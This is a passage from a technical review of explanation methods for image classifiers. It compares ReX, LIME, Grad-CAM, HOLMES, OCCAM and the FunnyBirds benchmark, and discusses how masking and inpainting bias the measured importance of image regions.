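Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Large and a vision transformer (ViT). The first two are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, while a ViT divides the picture into patches and computes relations among them. The pictures came from ImageNet, from two collections with hand-drawn object outlines (Pascal VOC and ECSSD), and from a "Photobombing" set, which they made by covering parts of ImageNet photographs with patches.

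Most of the other methods only score pixels or regions. To compare them, Chockler and colleagues ranked the pixels by each method's scores and then applied ReX's last step, restoring pixels in that order until the label returned. LIME, one of the strongest competitors, divides the picture into segments of similar pixels, masks random selections of segments and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. KernelSHAP works similarly but estimates Shapley values, a game-theory measure of each feature's average contribution. Integrated gradients fades the picture in from a blank one and adds up each pixel's effect on the classifier's score.

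The table gives the mean size of the resulting sets on ImageNet, as a share of the picture, and the share of each set that lies inside the object on ECSSD.

| Method | Size, ResNet50 | Size, ViT | Size, ConvNeXt | Inside object, ResNet50 | Inside object, ViT | Inside object, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 67% | 25% | 68% |
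| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 65% | 55% | 58% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% | 42% | 34% | 36% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

ReX produced the smallest sets on every network and dataset. Its lead over Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt was only half a percentage point, but ReX, unlike Grad-CAM, is a black-box method. On the ViT, Grad-CAM needed almost two-thirds of the picture, and its pixel ranking was no better than KernelSHAP's at finding the object. This suggests that Grad-CAM, in the form tested, does not suit this architecture.

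ReX did less well on the share of pixels inside the object. On ECSSD, LIME beat it on all three networks and Grad-CAM on two. Chockler and colleagues call the difference on ViT very small and give the shares as 73% for LIME and 72% for ReX, but these figures seem to come from another column of their results. They also point out that ReX's sets are smaller, so they contain fewer pixels outside the object even when the share outside is larger. That is a reasonable defence, and the set for a classifier that relies on the background should include pixels outside the object anyway.

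The order reverses on Pascal VOC. With ResNet50, 64% of ReX's set lay inside the object, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. ReX's share is almost the same on both collections, but the shares for Grad-CAM and LIME roughly halve on VOC. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which would be worth checking before anyone relies on the VOC figures.

On the Photobombing pictures, 97% of ReX's set for ResNet50 lay outside the added patches, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. The patches are evidently small, since 92% of KernelSHAP's set lay outside them even though it covered two-thirds of the picture.

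ReX took about 4 seconds per picture to build its map and about 6 seconds in total. LIME also took about 4 seconds to build its map, and RISE took about 10. Grad-CAM built its map almost instantly, but restoring pixels in the map's order brought its total to about 4 seconds. A ranking that leads to a small set makes restoring pixels faster, because the program checks the label as it adds them.

LIME depends on its initial segments in a way that ReX does not. Chockler and colleagues cite a brain-scan study by Blake and colleagues in which the segments had no medical meaning and LIME's results suffered. ReX also starts with random rectangles that have no medical meaning, but it keeps splitting them and averages over many partitions.

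### Deletion curves and a starfish with four explanations

Researchers often judge a ranking of pixels by two curves. For an insertion curve, they add pixels to a blank picture, highest-ranked first, and record the classifier's confidence in the label. A good ranking should make confidence rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. For a deletion curve, they remove pixels from the full picture in the same order, and a good ranking should make confidence fall quickly, giving a small area. Chockler and colleagues divide both areas by the classifier's confidence on the full picture, so the insertion score can exceed 1 if the classifier is more confident when it sees only part of the picture.

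ReX had the best insertion scores for ResNet50 on all four datasets. LIME beat it on all four for the ViT, and both LIME and Grad-CAM beat it on the Photobombing pictures for ConvNeXt. ReX did much worse on deletion, where lower scores are better. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it scored 0.34, while GradientSHAP, which is gradient-based like Grad-CAM, scored 0.10.

Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation. Their example is a photograph of a starfish with an insertion score of 0.97, which is very good, and a deletion score of 0.32, which looks poor. The responsibility map has four separate peaks, and each yields a set of pixels sufficient for "starfish". Removing one set leaves three others, so the classifier's confidence stays high until most of the peaks have been removed. A photograph of a bison, whose map has a single peak, has a deletion score of 0.1.

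The starfish example shows that a high deletion score doesn't always mean a bad ranking. Conversely, GradientSHAP has the best deletion score in that test, but its ranking needs 29% of the picture to restore the label. One possible reason is that deleting scattered pixels damages the whole picture, which disrupts the classification regardless of where the evidence is.

A low deletion score does not require a map to destroy information about the other explanations, although Chockler and colleagues say it does. A ranking that began with the few most critical pixels from each of the four peaks could make confidence fall quickly and still reflect all four. A ranking built to find one small sufficient set will naturally do worse on deletion, which is closer to a test of necessity, than on insertion, which is closer to a test of sufficiency.

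The starfish example also shows why it is useful to keep the map separate from the explanation. ReX outputs one set by default, but searching the same map again can find the others, including any on the background.

### Complete sets and the label that remains

To find complete sets, Kelly and Chockler work through ReX's ranking of pixels by responsibility, restoring each pixel in a blank picture and masking the same pixel in the original. They stop when the classifier gives the restored picture the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the masked picture. If its confidence on the restored picture still differs from its confidence on the full picture, they add adjustment pixels until the two agree to four decimal places. They start with low-responsibility pixels if the confidence is too high, and with high-responsibility pixels if it is too low.

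The tests covered ResNet50, the small network MobileNet and the transformer Swin-T, on about 4,000 ImageNet pictures and two other datasets. With ReX's ranking, a sufficient set averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the picture, compared with about 14% for LIME's. With Grad-CAM's ranking, it averaged 2,561 pixels on ResNet50 but 30,465 on Swin-T, so Grad-CAM has difficulty with more than one transformer.

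Matching the original confidence exactly required far more of the picture, about 53% with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. The confidence may therefore depend on half the picture even when the label depends only on a small patch. The share varied widely between pictures, and the washbasin mentioned earlier needed 82%. Lowering the required confidence to half the original made the complete sets smaller, but the adjustment pixels then had to make up more of the confidence.

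When the complete set is masked, the classifier gives the rest of the image a different label, which Kelly and Chockler call the inverse classification. For a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50's inverse label is "guenon", another monkey. The masked pixels lie around the muzzle, and Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network relies on the muzzle to tell a colobus from other monkeys. The rest of the picture is apparently enough for the network to classify it as some kind of monkey. Similarly, the inverse label is "leaf beetle" for a ladybug and "toilet seat" for the washbasin.

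ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy of categories, so Kelly and Chockler measured the distance between the two labels by counting the steps between them. A colobus and a guenon are close because both come under "monkey". The distances were generally not large, with a maximum of 24 steps, and were distributed similarly for all three networks. In one extreme case, MobileNet wrongly labelled a picture "ox" with a confidence of only 0.29. The picture's inverse label was "moped", and MobileNet labelled the adjustment pixels alone "picket fence".

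The labels a network gives after masking provide information that a sufficient set of pixels cannot. The muzzle pixels might be enough for "colobus", but only masking them shows that the network would otherwise choose a closely related animal. The inference from one picture is still tentative, because masking the muzzle leaves a hole with its own shape, and the new label may partly be a response to that hole. For example, a network could plausibly label a washbasin "toilet seat" because masking has left a hole in it.

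In their study of medical scans, Kelly and colleagues also used pixel values from complete sets to edit pictures. The edits changed 85% of the "healthy" labels on brain scans, under a fairly strict limit on how different the picture could look. Values from sufficient sets worked less well under such limits, which fits the idea that complete sets contain more of the evidence.

### Differences between architectures

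Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, tested whether different classifiers produce similar sufficient sets for the same photograph, as they would if the sets reflected only the photograph. They used 15 networks from five architectures and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They gave ReX the same random seed each time, so every network started with the same rectangles. The accuracy figures in the table come from the 500 pictures that had public labels.

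| Architecture | Mean size of the sufficient set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 23–25% | 80–84% |
| ResNet152 | 13–14% | 83–84% |
| ViT | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5–8% | 88–89% |
| EVA | 5–7% | 89% |

EVA is a transformer pretrained with a method designed to scale to very large models. The largest version tested has over a billion parameters and needed 5.4% of the image on average. Kelly and colleagues call such networks "myopic" and suggest that the small pixel sets may be a sign of overfitting, which would be worrying in medicine or driving.

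The evidence for overfitting is weak. The networks with the smallest sets were also among the most accurate, and Kelly and colleagues offer another explanation. Mostly blank images are unlike anything in the training data, and some networks may handle them better than others. Set size would then measure how well a network handles masked images as well as how little evidence it needs.

Factors other than architecture also affect the size of the set. ResNet50 needed 3.3% of the pixels in the tests by Chockler and colleagues, while the three ResNet152 networks in the other study needed about four times as much. The two studies took their trained networks from different software libraries, so differences in training or image preparation may matter as much as architecture.

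The sets also differed in location. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. The average between the best networks of each architecture ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT). Differences in size explain part of this low overlap, because a set covering 5% of the picture would score only 0.36 against one covering 23%, even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. The actual overlaps are still well below that.

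In a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks' sets clustered on the upper part of the shell, but ResNet152's lay in a different area. Most ImageNet pictures contain several sufficient sets, and ReX reported only the highest-ranked one for each network, so both areas might be sufficient for all of the networks. The difference therefore does not prove that the networks rely on different evidence. A more direct test would be to show each network the pixels in another network's set and see whether the label stays the same.

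Kelly and colleagues also found that sufficient sets were larger when the classifier was wrong, by 2.6 percentage points after they adjusted for differences between networks. They suggest using the size of the set as an extra check on classifications. The difference is statistically clear but probably too small for this check to detect many individual errors. For EVA's largest version, for example, the sets averaged 5.2% of the image when the label was correct and 6.5% when it was wrong.

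### Pixels without names

ReX can find a sufficient set that covers less than 1% of a picture, as it did for a photograph of a ladybug. It outputs a list of pixels, and researchers chose the names in these examples, such as "rear tyre" and "muzzle", after looking at those pixels. Kelly and Chockler do not claim that causal explanations are easier to interpret than other kinds. Kelly and colleagues avoid the word "explanation" for most of their paper, partly because it is unclear how useful such small sets would be to people.

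One of their pictures has the ImageNet label "grey fox", but the best networks all labelled it "hyena". The sufficient sets lay around the middle and rear of the body and left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise a grey fox. This makes sense, since the sets are sufficient for "hyena" and the tail might count against that label. But as with a saliency map, the location alone does not show which features of the body the networks responded to.

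In a photograph of a living room, a ConvNeXt network and an EVA network had sufficient sets of similar size in almost the same place, but ConvNeXt labelled the picture "television" and EVA labelled it "home theater". The location of the pixels cannot explain the different labels. Someone would have to work out what each network responded to in that region, which might be the screen, its frame or the furniture around it.

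## Removing named object parts and measuring the effect

ReX finds pixels that people then have to name. Other methods start with a named part, such as a bill or a wheel, then find it in the picture, remove it and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. The result is easier to read than a list of pixels, but it depends on whether the name fits, whether the part is outlined accurately and what replaces the removed pixels.

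The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Propose names for things in the picture.
2. Locate each named thing and mark its pixels.
3. Remove one of them by masking or inpainting, and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Run the classifier again and record the fall in confidence, s = f(original) − f(edited).

Here f is the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the original picture. Each removal starts afresh from that picture. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "hummingbird" with confidence 0.90, and someone removes the bill, the wings and the tail in turn:

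| Part removed | Confidence afterwards | s | Percentage fall | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | −1.79 |
| Wings | 0.85 | 0.05 | 6% | −0.46 |
| Tail | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0% | +0.39 |

The percentage fall is s divided by the original confidence, with any rise counted as zero. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a confidence p, magnify differences near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives an s of only 0.09 but lowers the log-odds by 2.40, more than removing the bill does here.

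The tail's negative score means that the classifier was more confident without it. Features with negative scores can explain mistakes. *CE-FAM* describes an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that ResNet50 labelled "goldfinch". Yellow counted strongly against the correct label, and masking the yellow patches corrected the prediction.

A score near zero is harder to interpret. The classifier may ignore the part, or other parts may be enough to keep the label, as in the duck example. The edit may also have failed to remove the part. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) uses the same difference in confidence to check for such failures. It counts an edit as successful if the drop in confidence correlates with a separate measure of the concept's importance.

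### HOLMES and its part detectors

*HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) automated an early form of this procedure. It takes part names from existing lists. If a class is missing from the lists, it uses the parts of a broader category, so a seagull gets the parts of a bird. It drops any part wholly inside another, such as a mouth inside a head, which reduces overlap but does not eliminate it. For example, a jaguar's parts are head, tail, legs, feet and fur, and the fur covers most of the other four.

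HOLMES then needs example pictures to learn what each part looks like. For 13 classes, Dibitonto and colleagues cropped these pictures from PASCAL-Part, a dataset with boxes drawn around object parts. For 81 ImageNet classes, they searched Google and Bing for phrases such as "sorrel head" (a sorrel is a reddish horse). After removing duplicates and outliers, they had about 320 pictures per part.

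The part detectors reuse the early layers of the classifier under study, here the convolutional network VGG16, and only their final layers are new. If a detector can recognise a head from those early layers, the classifier already computes features that distinguish heads. Because HOLMES needs access to these layers, it is not a black-box method.

To locate a part, HOLMES makes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the detector's output and selects the highest-scoring 17% of the pixels. It turns them grey, the average colour of ImageNet pictures, and records the percentage fall in the classifier's confidence. A part enters the explanation only if this fall exceeds 10% and the detector has an F1 score above 0.7 on test pictures. F1 combines the share of a detector's findings that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

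One of the jaguar photographs shows how the thresholds work. The detectors for feet and legs fell below 0.7, leaving fur, head and tail. The masks for feet and legs did include vegetation and other parts of the animal. Removing the fur or the tail lowered VGG16's confidence by more than 10%, so the explanation included both. The head scored zero only because its detector had not found it in this picture, but a reader who saw just the final explanation could conclude that VGG16 did not rely on the head.

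On average, removing one part lowered VGG16's confidence by 49% on PASCAL-Part and 42% on ImageNet. Removing the most important part in each picture lowered it by an average of 82% and 73%, respectively. The largest fall varied widely by class, averaging 95% for Persian cats but only 23% for zebras, perhaps because a zebra has stripes on every part.

These falls are hard to attribute to the parts alone, because every mask covers about 17% of the picture, whether the part is a torso or a tail. That is nearly half the area of an average ImageNet object. Dibitonto and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring parts, such as a horse's legs and hooves, can have very similar masks, so a single effect may be counted for both.

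Dibitonto and colleagues compared HOLMES with chance in a different test. They merged each picture's part heatmaps into one map and removed pixels in the order given by that map. As a baseline, they removed patches of similar pixels in random order. The area under the deletion curve was 0.58 times the baseline's (lower is better), and the area under the insertion curve was 1.77 times the baseline's (higher is better). The merged map therefore identifies important pixels better than chance, and about as well as an ordinary Grad-CAM map does. The comparison does not show how much confidence would fall if HOLMES greyed out a random 17% of the picture.

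### OCCAM and open-ended names

HOLMES can name only the parts on its lists, and it needs new detectors for every class. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lists and detectors with general-purpose models and, unlike HOLMES, is a black-box method. Gemma 3, a model that handles pictures and text, proposes concepts for each photograph without being limited to a fixed list. SAM 3, which outlines whatever a phrase describes, finds each concept's pixels. LaMa, an inpainting network, fills the hole left by removing them. OCCAM discards concepts that SAM 3 cannot outline and computes s for the rest, one at a time.

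OCCAM also pools the results in a graph, with nodes for classes, pictures, concepts and individual removals. A user can query the graph by class, for example to list the concepts in all pictures labelled "macaw" with the average fall in confidence for each. A language model then turns the answers into a written report on the class. Pooled effects could help to find shortcuts, such as a feeder whose removal lowers confidence in many hummingbird pictures.

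OCCAM removes concepts one at a time when it computes the scores, so it cannot measure dependencies between concepts, like the one between head and water in the duck example. Russo and colleagues say that the graph reveals such dependencies, but its links record facts such as which concept appears in which picture.

The main comparison is with the method from *CE-FAM*, which trains a side network to imitate a model that relates pictures to text, then locates concepts with heatmaps from the classifier's own layers. The pictures came from Broden, a collection with outlines for objects, parts, materials and colours. OCCAM found usable concept regions in 99.6% of the pictures and CE-FAM in 82.0%. Russo and colleagues then removed the regions each method had found and measured the effect, using 15,380 pictures per network.

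| Network | Average fall, CE-FAM | Average fall, OCCAM | Largest fall, CE-FAM | Largest fall, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

The average fall is taken over all the concepts removed from a picture, and the largest fall is for the concept that mattered most. OCCAM leads on both, by about three percentage points on the average and eight to ten on the largest fall. It also produced larger changes in log-odds, for example 4.57 against 3.37 on ResNet50. But the log-odds measure ignores direction, so if removing the hummingbird's tail had raised the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99, the tail would have counted as the most important concept in the picture.

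### Overlapping concepts and mask area

For a photograph of a macaw, OCCAM used the names "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". The outline of the macaw contains the other three parts, and feathers cover most of it. Removing "macaw" leaves only the background, so any classifier that recognises macaws from the bird itself will lose most of its confidence. The large drop results from the choice of name, and we can't tell from it which features of the bird the classifier used.

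Overlap of this kind could produce the figures on Broden. If two of four names cover most of the object, and removing either lowers the confidence by 95%, while removing the other two has no effect, the average fall is 47.5% and the largest is 95%. OCCAM's results for ResNet50 are close to this, at 47.2% and 93.9%. The averages are therefore consistent with whole objects accounting for the results, though they don't prove it.

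The written report on macaws has the same weakness. It lists parrot, avian, tropical bird, macaw and plumage as concepts with extremely large average drops, and beak and eye as concepts with very low ones. It suggests that the classifier does not rely mainly on the shape of the beak and eye. But four of the five high-scoring concepts probably cover the same region, the whole bird, and plumage covers nearly all of it. The beak and eye are small, and removing either leaves the feathers in place. A classifier that could recognise a macaw equally well from its beak or its feathers might produce the same scores.

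Tests on other pictures confirm that removing a whole object has a large effect. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) used inpainting to remove seals from photographs of ice. In eight pictures, the average confidence of a seal detector fell from 0.696 to 0.108. This is evidence that the detector responds to seals and not just to ice, but removing the whole seal cannot show whether the head, the outline or the dark colour mattered.

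A control for mask area would remove a random region of the same size from the same picture and compare the resulting drop with the drop from removing the part. The main *OCCAM* paper does not report this control. Russo and colleagues define a measure of mask area, but their Broden comparison excludes only masks that cover at least 99% of the picture. If OCCAM's masks were larger than CE-FAM's on average, that alone could explain OCCAM's lead.

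*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) controls for the size of the deleted region when testing a classifier that labels how photographs are composed. Deleting the regions that people had marked as evidence lowered the classifier's score much more than deleting random regions of the same area. But masks that covered too much, including the whole picture, could lower the score even further, although they matched the human masks less well. A large drop therefore shows that a mask is in the right place only if masks of the same size elsewhere have less effect.

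For a small part, an even better control would be a patch of equal size elsewhere on the same object. A patch of wing would be a stricter comparison for a beak than a random patch of sky, because it would show whether the beak matters more than other parts of the bird. Filling the control patches with LaMa too would show how much of the fall comes from inpainting artefacts. Russo and colleagues dismiss such artefacts because the edited pictures, as a group, are statistically close to the originals, but that is weaker evidence than this control would give.

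The localization test does not settle whether OCCAM isolates parts either. It uses ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an outline of the labelled object in each picture. For each picture, Russo and colleagues took the proposed concept whose name was closest to the ImageNet label and compared its region with that outline. The results were mixed:

- On ResNet18, OCCAM beat CE-FAM on all three measures. It located the object successfully in 68% of cases, against 53%.
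- On ResNet50, OCCAM put slightly more of its map's weight inside the object, but CE-FAM had more successful locations, 74% against 68%.
- On ViT-B/16, CE-FAM was better on all three measures, with 78% successful locations against 66%.

OCCAM's scores barely change from one network to another, as expected, since its outlines come from SAM 3 and not from the classifier. Russo and colleagues multiplied each outline by the classifier's Grad-CAM map to compare it with the other methods' heatmaps, but this step is not part of OCCAM. The test mostly measures how well SAM 3 outlines whole objects.

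Parts are harder to locate than objects, at least for CE-FAM. On Broden with ResNet50, *CE-FAM* reports locating 44% of objects but only 19% of parts, even when using the best of four candidate regions for each concept. SAM 3 may well locate parts better, but the ImageNet-S test can't check this because it has no part outlines.

### Removing one, two and three concepts

Russo and colleagues also tested models that classify pictures by matching them to text. The best known, CLIP, scores how well a picture fits each class name and picks the highest-scoring one. The researchers ranked the concepts that mattered to each model, adjusting the scores for size so that large regions would not rank highest just because they were large. They then removed the top three concepts in reverse order, from third to first.

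The accuracy of ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, fell from 0.76 on the original pictures to 0.26 with one concept removed, 0.13 with two and 0.08 with three. Accuracy fell by almost the same amounts in the other versions of CLIP. The accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model with a different training method, fell from 0.78 to 0.29, 0.17 and 0.14.

The loss of two-thirds of the accuracy after removing the third-ranked concept could mean that the models depend heavily on a few concepts, or that the removed region was most of the object. The size adjustment affects only the ranking, not how much of the picture is removed, and there is again no comparison with random regions.

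Russo and colleagues suggest that SigLIP is more robust because it relies on a wider range of evidence. After one removal, however, SigLIP kept 37% of its original accuracy, only slightly more than ViT-L/14's 34%. The gap was wider after three removals, at 18% against 11%. But each model lost its own top three concepts, so the regions removed for SigLIP may simply have been smaller. Removing the same regions for every model would be a fairer test.

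In the volleyball class, hair, whether blonde or dark, mattered for all the models. Smiling faces mattered for ViT-L/14 and SigLIP, and only SigLIP had "youth" among its main concepts. None of these is part of a volleyball, which suggests that the models recognise the class partly from typical players.

That reading is plausible, but removing these parts does not isolate the features they are named for. To remove a smiling face, LaMa has to erase the whole face, so the fall in confidence shows that the face matters, but not whether the smile does. Replacing the smile with a neutral expression would test the smile itself. "Youth" has no outline, so SAM 3 presumably marks the whole young person. Removing that person would also remove the hair, the face and possibly the arms reaching for the ball.

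### Ratings of the class reports

The evidence for OCCAM's written reports is limited. Russo and colleagues chose five ImageNet-S classes at random and had a language model write reports from the same results in three formats: plain text, a structured file and the graph. Four other language models and 30 people recruited online rated each report from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.31 for plain text, 4.23 for the structured file and 4.78 for the graph.

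With five classes, one extra point on one report raises a judge's average by 0.2, so ChatGPT's preference for the graph over plain text (4.80 against 4.60) is a difference of a single point. The human average rose only from 4.55 to 4.70, and Russo and colleagues say that the human ratings are not a formal user study. One of the other judges, Gemma 27B, is from the same family as the model that proposed the concepts.

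The judges rated how well each report was grounded in a set of pictures. They could check that macaws have colourful plumage, but they had no independent way to know whether the classifier used that feature. A report could therefore score 5 for describing macaws accurately even if it was wrong about the classifier.

### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made artificial birds whose parts they could remove exactly, because photographs do not come with a correct answer for how much each part contributes to a label. Every bird has the same plain body, to which a program attaches a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. There are four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four pairs of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings, which give 2,592 combinations. The classes are 50 of these combinations, chosen at random. The program also adds background objects and varies the lighting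 and viewpoint.

To remove a beak, the program redraws the same scene without it, so it doesn't need to outline the beak or fill in a hole. Zero to five parts were also removed at random from half the training pictures, so the classifier was trained on birds with missing parts such as beaks. If the remaining parts fit several classes, training treats all those classes as equally correct.

Hesse and colleagues calculate the "ground truth" importance of a part by removing it alone and measuring how far the classifier's raw score for the class falls. They put the term in quotation marks because it assumes a simplified classifier that handles each part separately. This assumption matters because only 50 of the 2,592 possible part combinations are classes, so four parts usually identify a bird as surely as five, and most of the labels are overdetermined. The method gives the exact effect of removing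 each part alone, but that effect is only one aspect of how the parts produce the label.

To test an explanation method, Hesse and colleagues add up the values of its saliency map within each part and rank the five parts by the totals. They compare this with the ranking by actual effect, using the Spearman correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The final score rescales the average over N pictures to run from 0 to 1:

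SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) Σ ρₙ

SD stands for "single deletion". A method that always swapped the two most important parts but ranked the rest correctly would have a ρ of 0.9 and an SD of 0.95. One whose rankings were unrelated to the real effects would score 0.5. Hesse and colleagues report these scores for four methods that work with all three of their main networks:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
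|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its estimated effect on the score. It was barely better than a random ranking on any network. RISE on the transformer did best of these, but its 0.79 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.58. On ResNet-50, no method scored far above 0.5. Two methods designed for transformers scored 0.74 and 0.76 on ViT-B/16. BagNet, a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the results, also reached 0.76 with its built-in explanations. LIME scored 0 in the published results only because Hesse and colleagues used a version that marks pixels as important or unimportant, which gives no ranking.

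The published score for ProtoPNet is wrong. ProtoPNet is a network that explains its labels by comparing patches of the picture with patches from training pictures. Its score of 0.24, the worst in the comparison, would mean that it tended to rank the parts in reverse. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the code, and correcting it raised the score to 0.75. Replacing rectangular boxes with ProtoPNet's detailed similarity maps raised it to 0.83, the best in the comparison. One box had covered almost the whole bird and given the eyes a high importance, while the similarity map gave them none.

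Most of the methods were better at finding a set of important parts than at ranking them. One example is integrated gradients on VGG16, with the sign of each pixel's effect ignored. Keeping only the parts it marked as important preserved the label in 99% of pictures, and removing those parts changed the label in 97%. The sets were nearly always sufficient and necessary, but the ranking score was only 0.69. A set of all five parts would also pass both tests, so Hesse and colleagues check whether a method marks parts or background objects that have little effect, which integrated gradients rarely did in this setup.

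Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a similar synthetic dataset for medical images. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reproduced the RISE scores on all three networks to within 0.005. It also tested methods against the effects of inpainting parts and replacing their texture, and treated those results as separate from the original scores because each kind of edit sets a different target.

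Dibitonto and colleagues and Russo and colleagues used only photographs to test HOLMES and OCCAM. FunnyBirds could test the methods' weak points by measuring how often they name the right parts, outline them accurately and remove them cleanly. It could not test whether s is a good measure of importance, because it defines importance in almost the same way. A method that located and removed every part perfectly would get a nearly perfect score and still miss the same backup causes.

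FunnyBirds images are also easier to explain than photographs. Removing a background object rarely affected the classifiers, and when Hesse and colleagues used real photographs as backgrounds, the networks learned to ignore those too. So a method could do well on FunnyBirds but fail to detect that a classifier relies on the feeder next to a hummingbird.

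## How masking, inpainting and editing change the answer

The FunnyBirds program can redraw a scene without the beak, but in a photograph something has to replace a removed part, and the classifier responds to the replacement too. If a black patch over a hummingbird's bill lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, part of the drop may come from the missing bill and part from the patch, but the score s measures only the total drop.

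*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that covering a patch with a fixed value is unbiased when the features inside the patch are statistically independent of those outside. Photographs don't meet this condition, since a hummingbird's head makes a bill very likely. The alternative is to average the classifier's output over many plausible contents for the patch, given the rest of the picture. This requires a model of what is plausible, which would most likely fill the region in front of a hummingbird's head with a bill.

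### What each replacement keeps and adds

| Replacement | What stays the same | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or mean colour | All pixels outside the mask | A flat shape with sharp edges |
| Random noise | All pixels outside the mask | A grainy texture that is rare in photographs |
| Blur | Pixels outside the mask and coarse colours inside it | A soft patch that may still show the part |
| Patch from another image | All pixels outside the mask | New content, possibly evidence for another class |
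| Dropped tokens | The other tokens and their positions | No pixels, but a gap that training did not include |
| Inpainting | Usually all pixels outside the mask | Invented content that fits the surroundings |
| Full generative edit | Whatever the editor happens to preserve | Invented content, possibly anywhere |

Dropping tokens works only in vision transformers. These networks turn each patch of the picture, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token, marked with its position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a researcher with access to the network's internals can delete the tokens for a region before the network compares them with the rest. The positions of the remaining tokens still show the region's outline, which can be a clue to the class.

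Generative edits can change areas well outside the region they are meant to change. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* compared 368 edited photographs with the masks given to three editing tools. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the mask was 34.5% for one tool, and 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. If a classifier's confidence falls after an edit by the first tool, the cause could easily be something other than the named part.

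Mild fills such as blur have the opposite weakness of leaving too much of the original region behind. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) reports that blur, mean colour and a low-frequency fill each tend to weaken a region too much or too little when used alone, and combines all three.

### The flatworm and the crossword puzzle

When part of an image is masked, a classifier can respond to the masked regions instead of the parts of the picture that remain. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) first measured the resulting distortion, which they call "missingness bias", in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

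Their best-known example is a photograph of a flatworm that both a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, labelled correctly. They removed the most salient patches, the least salient patches or a random selection. With the patches blacked out, ResNet-50 classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". With the same patches dropped as tokens, ViT-S classified it as "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. A picture dotted with black squares looks something like a crossword, so ResNet-50's label for the randomly masked image was reasonable, but it reveals little about how the model recognises flatworms.

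Jain and colleagues found the same thing when they blacked out a random half of each of 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures. ResNet-50's labels became concentrated in a few classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's labels stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its labels quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which should have done little harm. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones, while ViT-S switched to related classes.

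This comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. In an additional test that separates them, ViT-S with blacked-out patches showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. A good part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer, not from dropping tokens.

Jain and colleagues found that changing the colour of the mask didn't reduce the bias in ResNet-50. Results were similar with the dataset mean, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise pictures blurred all over. Very large patches also caused less bias than small ones. This is mildly good news for explanations by parts, since one solid mask over a wing may distort the result less than scattered squares covering the same area.

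For CIFAR-10, the researchers enlarged the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and fine-tuned their ImageNet networks on them. ResNet-50 again changed its labels faster than ViT-S as random patches were removed, each covering a little more than 2 by 2 of the original pixels. The result may not apply to networks that take CIFAR-10 pictures at their native size, where a mask covering the same area creates far fewer edges for the network to respond to.

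### The effect on LIME

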